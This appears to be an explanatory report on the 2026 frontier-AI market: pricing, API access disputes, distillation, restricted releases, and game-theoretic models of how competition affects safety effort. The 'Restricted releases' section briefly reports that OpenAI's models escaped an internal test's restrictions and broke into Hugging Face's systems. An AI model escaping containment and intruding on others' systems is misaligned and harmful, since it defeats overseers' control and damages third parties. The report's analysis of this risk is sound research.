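Now suppose B's model is only 10% better at coding and 10% worse at translation. B can charge 1.1q and win only the coding work, or charge 0.9q and win both, which brings in 1.8q. B chooses the lower price and takes all the work. A can't prevent this by choosing a different q, because B's best price rises and falls with q. Mahmood lets A set its price only once. A real developer could cut its price in response, and the two would undercut each other again.

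### Price cuts and price rises

OpenAI announced the largest price cut of the summer on 30 July 2026, in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). It cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%, to $12, and left the price of the flagship, Sol, unchanged. Three weeks later it cut Sol's price by more than 20% (Business Standard, *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%*, 2026). Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak.

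OpenAI attributed the July cuts to cheaper inference. It said that Sol, under human direction, had rewritten some of the software that runs the models, which helped lower serving costs by 20%. Sol had also run experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient, according to OpenAI. If those gains compound, they lower the cost per token by about 30%, far less than the 80% cut in Luna's price. The rest must have come from other savings, which OpenAI did not quantify, or from a smaller profit on each token. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* suggests that cheap Chinese competitors probably played a role, and notes that Microsoft was openly promoting its own models as cheaper than OpenAI's. OpenAI made its deepest cuts where customers had the most cheap alternatives, which supports the view that competition played a role.

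The fall is much larger over a longer period. Yeni Şafak cites data from the investment research company Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, presumably per million tokens.

An average like this can fall without any developer cutting its prices. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the average price on its gateway would have been essentially flat in July if customers had used the same mix of models as in June, so the whole decline came from customers sending more work to cheaper models. In August the average fell another 23.2%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. The cut to Luna probably contributed, because it took effect only at the end of July.

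The newest models have become more expensive. Willison found that OpenAI charged twice as much for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra, which Vercel added to its gateway on 3 September, costs twice as much per token as Sol. OpenAI cut the price of its old flagship about two weeks before it offered a better model at a much higher price. One would expect this if customers pay mainly for how much better a model is than its nearest rival.

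Scarce compute may also have kept prices up. Demand for Anthropic's coding tool was so strong in the spring that the company had frequent outages and ran short of compute, according to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*. A developer that cannot serve all its customers has little reason to cut prices, whether or not its model is the best.

### Open models' traffic and Anthropic's revenue

Customers of Vercel's gateway have moved a lot of their work to open-weight models in 2026, but much less of their spending. The table's June figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), the July figures from Vercel's report on that month, the August figures from TechCentral.ie, and the September figures from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

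| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |
| September | over 71% | about 23% | not given |

In July the average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from everyone else. This ratio overstates how much more Anthropic can charge for the same work, because Anthropic sells no models at the lowest prices. Its cheapest model on the gateway costs about two thirds of the average price per token, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth and DeepSeek's V4 Flash a sixteenth.

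The spending figures also show that some open-weight models now compete for higher-priced work. Vercel attributes more than 90% of the July increase in open-weight spending to two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. Their newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, handled a significant volume of work at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Closed models still did the most expensive work. Based on the shares in the table, the average closed-model token cost about six times as much as an open-weight token in July and about eight times as much in September.

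Anthropic's share of spending then fell to about 32% in Vercel's November index, half its share the previous December, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. OpenAI's share rose over the same period from about 9% to nearly 15%. Vercel may have changed what it counts, but a December share of about 64% for Anthropic fits its earlier reports, so the fall is probably real. OpenAI gained much less than Anthropic lost, so the customers who left Anthropic cannot all have gone to OpenAI.

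But Anthropic's total revenue was still growing quickly in October, so Vercel's gateway is a poor guide to the company's whole business. Vercel's customers chose a service that lets them change models by editing one line of code. Clubic raises this as a caveat to the finding that three quarters of teams leave a model within a month of its peak, and that six in ten of those teams go to another developer. Vercel also values every request at list price, so its figures leave out discounts.

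Spending data from Ramp, which tracks American companies' card payments and invoices, suggest that most businesses are slower to experiment. Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that only 5.8% of businesses that bought AI in June used platforms that serve many models, its best proxy for the use of open-weight and Chinese models. Of these businesses, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so most were adding cheap models to expensive ones. The group spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, against about $11 for the median AI buyer. Heavy users like these are few but account for a large part of the market. In later Ramp data, 1% of companies provided 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

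### A commodity or a premium product?

Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* argues that frontier models are becoming a commodity, a product that customers buy mainly on price. Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released competitive models at lower prices within eight days in July. There may eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three, which would reduce the profit on model access and make products built on the models more valuable.

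Weak demand for Fable 5 seemed to support this. In its first month back on the market, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* called it the best model available but concluded that most businesses would not pay its price, about twice Sol's, for better performance. Demand may also have been weak because export controls had kept Fable 5 off the market for three weeks and because, as Mint reports, some users disliked its guardrails.

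Astra's launch suggests that businesses will still pay a high price for a model they value. TechCentral.ie reports that within two days Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models through the gateway. In its first 12 days it took 7.7% of all spending there, compared with 3.7% for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier at the same price. Willison had argued in May that companies' complaints about large AI bills were a sign of a product worth buying. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had moved business customers from heavily discounted plans to full API rates, and revenue kept rising.

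Amodei thinks selling through an API will last because the technology changes so fast. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that new uses appear every few months and that any finished product may soon be out of date, while an API lets customers build directly on the latest model. He also argued that tokens differ greatly in value, and that a few that help a drug company improve a molecule may be worth far more than a few that tell someone to restart a computer. He expected other arrangements, such as payment for results, to exist alongside the API.

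His argument explains why customers might always want API access, but not why they would keep paying one developer a high price when rivals can offer the same access. To keep charging a high price, a developer needs a model that does valuable work better than its rivals' models do.

Falling prices need not reduce revenue if customers use enough extra tokens. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan, quoted in Yeni Şafak, thinks even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending if usage kept growing at its current pace. Usage would have to rise at least tenfold to offset a cut that large. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* found that spending on tokens barely grew in August and September, although volumes rose, and attributed this mainly to falling prices at the frontier. Spending then recovered in early October to 1.5% above its August peak. Ramp also heard that customers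 had more leverage than OpenAI and Anthropic in contract negotiations.

API prices in 2026 fit a market that is part commodity and part premium product. The boundary between the two is moving upward, so work that needed an expensive model in the spring could go to a cheap one by the autumn. A developer that stopped improving its models would have less and less work for which it could charge a premium, so even a short pause has a commercial cost. Leading lets a developer charge a temporary premium on the hardest work, which is far short of the permanent monopoly that some people expect from AGI.

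### How fees affect spending on safety

Pricing power can also affect how much a developer spends on making its models safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one API provider that sells to several competing companies. In one example, the companies are travel agencies that use the provider's model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency faces fines or damage to its reputation. In the main version of Tsoy's model, the provider bears none of these losses.

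The provider still has a reason to make the chatbot safer, because agencies will pay more for a model that makes fewer costly mistakes. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. It bargains with each agency separately over the fee.
3. Each agency decides whether to pay for additional safety training of its own.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The provider invests before it bargains with the agencies over fees, so it gets only part of the value it creates. Its bargaining power determines how large that part is. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the provider $6 million and benefit ten agencies by $1 million each. If the provider can capture half of that $10 million through higher fees, it gets $5 million and loses $1 million on the project. It therefore does not invest, although the provider and agencies together would have been $4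 million better off.

The agencies would collectively be willing to pay the missing $1 million, but each negotiates alone. Per-token fees, which are usual for an API, discourage agencies from using the model. Tsoy finds that the provider earns more and invests more in safety if it charges a flat subscription on top of inference costs.

Competition between the agencies, by contrast, leads each to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others. If the provider invests more in safety, the agencies invest less, but never so much less that the final product becomes less safe. A legal minimum for safety never lowers investment in the model, but if the minimum is too strict, agencies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

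In Tsoy's model, a provider with more bargaining power invests at least as much in safety as one with less, and often more. A lead over rivals should increase a developer's bargaining power, so one might expect leaders to spend more on safety and close competition to reduce that spending. Tsoy does not show this, because his main model has only one provider. With several, providers might also compete by offering safer models.

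His model also covers only ordinary errors, not catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay extra for a chatbot that gives its customers fewer wrong answers. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop someone else from using the same model to build a biological weapon, because most of the people those safeguards protect are not its customers. A developer that invests in such safeguards cannot expect to recover much of the cost through its API fees, no matter how far ahead it is.

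## API access: refusing rivals and holding models back

A developer that sells through an API chooses its customers as well as its prices. It can refuse to sell to a company, limit how many tokens the company may buy, offer it only an older model, or compete with it using a newer one. Any of these can ruin a customer whose product depends on the API, even if the price per token stays the same.

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that ran largely on Anthropic's models. In February 2025 Anthropic launched its own tool, Claude Code, and began competing with one of its best customers. A year later Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares. Brookings expects more conflicts like this, because developers that can't make much money from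 models alone will try to make it from finished applications.

### When refusing a customer pays

Suppose a company sells a coding tool that runs on a developer's model. The company takes in $100 million a year and pays the developer $60 million for tokens that cost $30 million to serve, so the developer earns $30 million. The developer also sells its own coding tool. If it cuts the company off, it loses the $30 million, but some of the company's users will switch to its tool. If they all did, the developer would take in $100 million from them, spend $30 million on inference and perhaps $10 million on support, and keep $60 million. Cutting the company off is therefore more profitable if more than half of the users switch.

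How many users switch depends on the developer's lead. If the company can replace the model with an equally good one, few of its users will leave, and the developer will mainly have handed a large customer to a rival developer. If no other model comes close, most users will move to a product that offers the model.

No realistic price protects a developer from a customer that buys tokens to build a competing model, though a very high price could in principle have the same effect as refusing access.

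### Distillation and the clauses against it

Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. A rival sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The rival still needs a model to start from and compute to train it, but can skip some of the research that made the stronger model good.

A rival could buy ten billion output tokens of answers for $300,000 at the $30 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In the earlier example of a $1 billion training run, a lead was worth $250 million a month to the developer that held it, or about $8 million a day. If copying the answers let the rival catch up one day sooner, the leader would lose more than 25 times what it had charged for them. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much time distillation saves, but even a small saving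 would be enough to worry a leader.

Developers do distill each other's models. Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his AI company, xAI, had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek and other Chinese startups of distillation.

The three largest API providers all forbid customers to use their services to build competing models, in terms that Brookings quotes. Google's customers may not use its services "to develop models that compete with the Services", and OpenAI's may not use outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's terms go further and forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Brookings points out that Anthropic could apply this to Cursor, or to a company that sells legal or financial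 software, because Anthropic now offers tools for that work too.

In practice, Anthropic's terms let it choose which competitors to serve. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI, which had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with GPT-5 on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to speed up its own development. But it sells Claude to Meta and Microsoft, which also build models. The terms are hard to enforce, and Amodei has admitted that Anthropic is "not perfectly good at preventing" other developers from using its models internally.

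Refusal has not obviously held these rivals back, since OpenAI released the much-admired Astra a year after Anthropic cut it off.

### Windsurf, 2025

Windsurf was a startup whose coding tool ran on Anthropic's models. In 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy it, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to the models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, complained publicly that Anthropic had given his company less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for everything it used.

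Brookings suspects another motive, since Anthropic was then trying to sell Claude Code to the same customers. Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. OpenAI's purchase fell through, the startup Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Windsurf regained full access to Claude. Cognition sells a coding agent that competes with Claude Code, so Anthropic would have had little reason to restore access if it had mainly wanted to weaken a competing tool.

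The episode was still alarming for other customers, since Windsurf had lost its main supplier because of who might soon own it.

### Cursor, 2026

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and was already training a model jointly with Cursor. The sale closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

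OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It cited Musk's admission about xAI and said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI also said it was newly accountable for how customers used Astra, which it was about to release. It gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it would not provide any new models in the meantime.

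Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, objected that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Cursor relied far more on Anthropic's models. Anthropic kept supplying them, and its co-founder Tom Brown promised to keep increasing the compute that served Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, from which it was renting a great deal of compute.

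The cutoff would also have been incomplete. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or by going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. This would have spared them some of the disruption, but if the models' answers still passed through Cursor's software, SpaceX might have been able to collect them for distillation anyway.

In the end, OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that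 the two companies had made technical progress that allowed the models to stay.

The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI also gave no details of the protections. Clubic relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its own stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centers to OpenAI. If the protections are real, OpenAI got them by threatening to cut off access, which suggests that the right to refuse a customer has some value even when a developer never uses it.

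The dispute still hurt Cursor, which had to wait about three months after Astra's release to get the model under its own contract. Vercel found that customers move to new models within weeks, so a coding tool limited to older models can lose customers quickly.

### Where a refused customer can go

Brookings argues that cutting off a competitor may not work at present, because the competitor can switch between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all sell models good enough to build a coding tool on. The danger is that all three will refuse the same customers. They had almost 90% of the market for business customers at the end of 2025, and all three now sell coding tools and other applications.

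Open-weight models are the last resort, since developers can't withdraw them once customers have downloaded them. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. But it has since told two US House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The committees found no American open model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

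OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. If the government restricted those models, both companies would have more power over customers with no alternative, whether or not they intended that.

### Restricted releases

Developers also withhold whole models, or some of a model's capabilities, from nearly everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, including Google and Microsoft, for defensive work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first.

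There is a good safety case for such limits. In July, OpenAI's models escaped the restrictions of an internal test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that keeps a model behind an API can check who is using it, block dangerous requests and withdraw access, but not once it has published the model's parameters. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, explains in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that people modify open-weight models to answer questions the models would previously have refused.

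The same limits can help a developer commercially. A rival that can't use a model can't distill it or build a competing product on it, while the developer can keep using it. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, thinks American developers calling for slower progress have both "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere, but he warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

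Since both motives can lead to the same restriction, its details are more informative than the developer's stated reason.

| Detail | More likely if safety is the main reason | More likely if advantage is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer withholds | Functions that could do serious harm | Functions that would help a competitor |
| Whom it admits | Anyone who passes a security check, including rivals | Customers that do not compete with it |
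| When it relaxes the limits | After tests show that its safeguards work | After a rival releases a similar model |
| How it uses the model itself | Under strict limits of its own | Freely, in its research and products |

Astra's limits look mainly like a safety measure, because OpenAI sells the rest of the model and gives up revenue from customers who would pay for the cyber functions. Anthropic's decision to share Mythos Preview with Google and Microsoft also suggests a safety motive, although these rivals are also partners that resell its other models. The motive for limiting Argon is harder to judge, since a developer might limit a new model at launch because it lacks the compute to serve everyone.

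The Cursor agreement is ambiguous too. In August OpenAI cited its responsibility for Astra as one reason for ending the contract, but in December it supplied Astra to the same owner. Outsiders could judge whether the new protections addressed the original concern if OpenAI published them.

### Selling the best model or keeping it

A developer might also reserve its best model for its own research instead of selling it. Selling a model doesn't stop its developer from using it internally, so whether to sell it is a separate decision from how to divide scarce compute between customers and research.

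The cost of withholding a model depends on what rivals can offer customers instead. The leader in the earlier pricing example makes $400 million a month by selling 100 trillion tokens of its new model at $5 per million, $4 above inference cost. If it has a large lead, its old model may still be the best on the market, and customers might buy just as many tokens of it at $4 per million. In a close race, a rival's model might be better than the old one, and the leader might lose half its customers and be able to charge the rest only $2. This comparison assumes that the new model would earn the same in both cases and that the old one costs as much to run as the new one.

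| Monthly profit | Large lead | Close race |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the new model | $400 million | $400 million |
| Sells only the old model | $300 million | $50 million |
| Cost of withholding the new model | $100 million | $350 million |

A developer loses little by withholding its best model if it is far ahead, but a lot if a rival is just behind. Close competition therefore gives outsiders some assurance that they can buy something near the best model that exists. If one developer pulled far ahead, the public might not know how good its best model was.

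The calculation changes if the developer sells the new model but moves half its compute to research for a month. It would lose $250 million in sales and save nothing on inference, because the chips cost as much to run for its own researchers as for customers. If the extra research brings its next model forward by a week, that week must be worth at least $250 million for the developer to break even. That is roughly $1 billion a month, four times the value of a month's lead in the earlier example.

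A developer that expected only the usual premium for a better model would therefore keep selling access. A developer would give that compute to its researchers instead only if it expected a much larger speedup or a much larger prize. It couldn't forgo those sales indefinitely without outside money, and Anthropic needs customers more than Google does because it has fixed compute bills.

### What antitrust law can do

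A customer refused API access has little recourse under American antitrust law. Brookings explains that under a Supreme Court decision, even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with its competitors. A developer with two strong rivals faces even less legal risk when it refuses.

Brookings prefers a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, proposed by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research program at Vanderbilt University, to a ban on developers selling applications, because developers bring useful skills to markets such as coding. To create the rule, Congress would probably have to pass a new law similar to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which it considered in 2022. Brookings thinks this is unlikely in the current political climate.

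Such a rule would also be hard to apply. Cursor's new owner included a company whose founder had admitted breaking OpenAI's terms, so Cursor was no longer quite like OpenAI's other customers, and a court might well find the refusal reasonable. Windsurf had a better case, because Anthropic acted on a sale that had not happened yet. A regulator would also have to let developers refuse dangerous functions to people they haven't vetted, without letting them use safety as a pretext for refusing competitors.

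The House committees that questioned Cursor recommended another approach, a national program to develop American open-weight models, with lawful access to advanced American models for training. This could permit some of the distillation that developers now forbid. Customers would have a better fallback, but the leading developers would lose some of the reward for staying ahead. Nobody could withdraw the resulting models if they proved dangerous.

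### How control over access changes the prize

A leading developer gains more from its lead if it controls who can use its model. It can win application customers by refusing to supply its competitors, and can demand better terms from those it does supply. The developer in second place can't count on buying the best model for its products or its research, which makes second place less valuable.

Under the rule from the first section, even a small shift in value from second place to first can make a careful developer hurry. Suppose first place is worth 9, second place is worth 2, and hurrying would cause the developer 4 of harm. Half the difference between first and second place is 3.5, which is less than the harm, so the developer is careful. If control over access shifts 1 from second place to first, the places are worth 10 and 1. Half the difference is now 4.5, so the developer hurries,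 even though the total to be won hasn't changed.

In 2026 the shift was probably small, because refused customers had other suppliers and rivals could build their own tools. It would be much larger if one developer got so far ahead that nobody else could supply a substitute. A developer that expects this has reason to hurry, even if refusing customers has gained it little so far.

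## A model of the race: how the size of a lead sets safety effort

Safety precautions come in degrees, although the examples so far have shown developers as either hurried or careful. How much care a developer can take without losing the race depends partly on how far ahead it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this relationship. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Much of the later theory of AI races builds on the paper or disputes it.

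In this model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, regardless of the precautions the other teams took.

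A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care which team builds a safe AI, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Companies can have high enmity without disliking each other, because e is the share of the value of winning that a team loses when a rival wins safely. In the API access example, first place was worth 9 and second place 2, so the runner-up lost 7 out of 9 and e was about 0.78. When control over access changed the values to 10 and 1, e rose to 0.9.

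### How careful the leader can be

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know both capabilities, and that the follower is behind by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a little less than s − D. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of almost s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

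s − D > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e).

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for the top team, whatever the number of teams, with D as its lead over the second.

| Leader's advantage D | Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
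| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

When D is 0.1 and e is 0.2, the follower could beat a leader at s = 0.5 by dropping its own safety to 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.4. It would expect the same payoff from letting the leader win (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win at a safety level of 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.5, which is more than the 0.48 it would expect from losing.

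A narrow lead is dangerous because the leader can take few precautions before a less careful follower overtakes it. When two teams are level, even a tiny cut in safety wins the race, so each keeps undercutting the other until neither takes any precautions. At e = 1, both then get a payoff of 0. With full precautions on both sides, each would have had an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5.

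The formula gives the safest stable outcome, but there are others. If the follower in the second row took no precautions, the leader would have to reduce its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead. Neither team could then do better by changing its choice alone. The follower would prefer the leader to choose a safety level of 0.5, so it is natural to expect the safer outcome, but the teams could get stuck at the worse one.

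D is the lead divided by the delay that full precautions would cause. If full precautions would delay a developer by a year, a lead of seven weeks (Epoch AI's median for the top model) gives a D of about 0.13. The leader could then take 13% of full precautions at e = 1, or 67% at e = 0.2. If better tools halved the delay to six months, the same lead would allow twice as much safety, up to the maximum of 100%. Research that makes precautions quicker therefore helps in the same way as a longer lead.

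### More teams make the top two closer

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and µ. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1). If µ is 1, the gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. If e is also 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the chance of disaster is therefore about 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

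Merging teams makes the race safer in this case, even if the merged team is no more capable than the best of the original teams. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. They see less scope for changing µ, which depends mostly on the technology. A large µ means that teams differ a lot in capability compared with what they could gain by cutting corners.

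### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The teams might not know how capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Conditions | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
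| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, two teams that know nothing both take full precautions. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 0.1/µ, or 5 percentage points, which adds 0.05 to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an unnecessary 10% risk of disaster, which subtracts 0.05, so it gains nothing. In general, teams that know nothing choose s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

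If these two teams learn what their capabilities are, then three quarters of the time they find that the gap is less than 1, and the leader cuts its precautions. The rest of the time the leader takes full precautions, as it would have without the information, so in this case the information can only make the race more dangerous.

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low. The winner is then reckless only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the top two are close, which is much more common. But with low enmity and a small µ, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the bottom row, because the leader can take fewer risks once it sees even a small gap.

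Adding teams can even reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak.

A team might not know its own capability because, as Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013, organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Frontier developers in 2026 are closer to the case in which every team knows every team's capability, because they can test each other's released models through an API. They know much less about their rivals' unreleased models.

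### When a small advantage does not decide the race

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) call this assumption extreme in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft. They argue that progress depends on many uncertain things, including advances in algorithms, so a slightly higher score should make a team only somewhat more likely to win.

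This change matters most when teams are level. Suppose two level teams have an enmity of 1, and cutting safety by 0.1 raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If both are at s = 0.5, the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected value by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The cut also adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers it by 0.05. The two effects cancel, so the teams settle at s = 0.5, whereas the original model predicts s = 0.

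Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge of teams' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small advantages are nearly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge is often safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and only those that learn they are close still have a strong reason to cut corners. So whether developers should publish what their models can do depends on how much a small lead is worth, and the short-lived leads of 2026 look far from decisive.

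Uncertainty also means that a team far behind might win, and teams that are behind tend to take more risks. Emery and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues (2021) in which a larger gap between teams raises the risk of disaster if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low. A long lead can therefore be dangerous if the follower thinks losing would be a catastrophe, because it may take reckless risks to catch up.

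### Speed against safety with a limited budget

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as a matter of luck. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), instead models how each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the paper calls doom, but delays AGI.

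In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

To see why in a simplified version, suppose that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the firms' total speed. If one of two equal firms becomes 10% faster, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative increase of about 5%. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative increase of about 9%. In both cases, the extra speed makes the firm's AGI less safe if it wins, so a firm has more reason to trade safety for speed when it has more rivals.

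The cost of research may keep the number of competitors small. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a contest in which every team must pay for its research whether or not it wins. It finds that only the most competitive teams take part, and concludes that there are unlikely ever to be very many of them. But the danger rises even when the number of firms grows from two to five, and several companies released competitive frontier models in the summer of 2026.

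### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* identifies a critical market size, which appears to mean a number of firms. A firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit if the market is smaller than this. In a larger market, firms still race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

A firm suffers from doom whether or not it is in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita work.

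Suppose each firm gets 10 if it wins safely, 0 if a rival wins safely, and −50 if the race ends in doom.

| Chance that AGI causes doom | Firm's expected payoff if it wins | Firm's expected payoff if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | −5 |
| 30% | −8 | −15 |

At a 30% chance of doom, the firm would rather nobody built AGI, which would leave it with a payoff of 0. But if somebody is going to build it, the firm would rather do so itself, for an expected payoff of −8, than let a rival do so, for −15. Achieving AGI stops being worthwhile when the chance of doom passes one in six, where the expected gain (10 × 5/6) equals the expected loss (50 × 1/6). In this example, the critical market size is the number of firms at which competition pushes the risk past that point.

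Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot produce this result, because one of their teams always builds the AI and no team's payoff can fall below 0. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AGI development as an investment whose timing a firm can choose. It describes a "suicide region", where competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. It also finds that well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment, even when the risk is existential.

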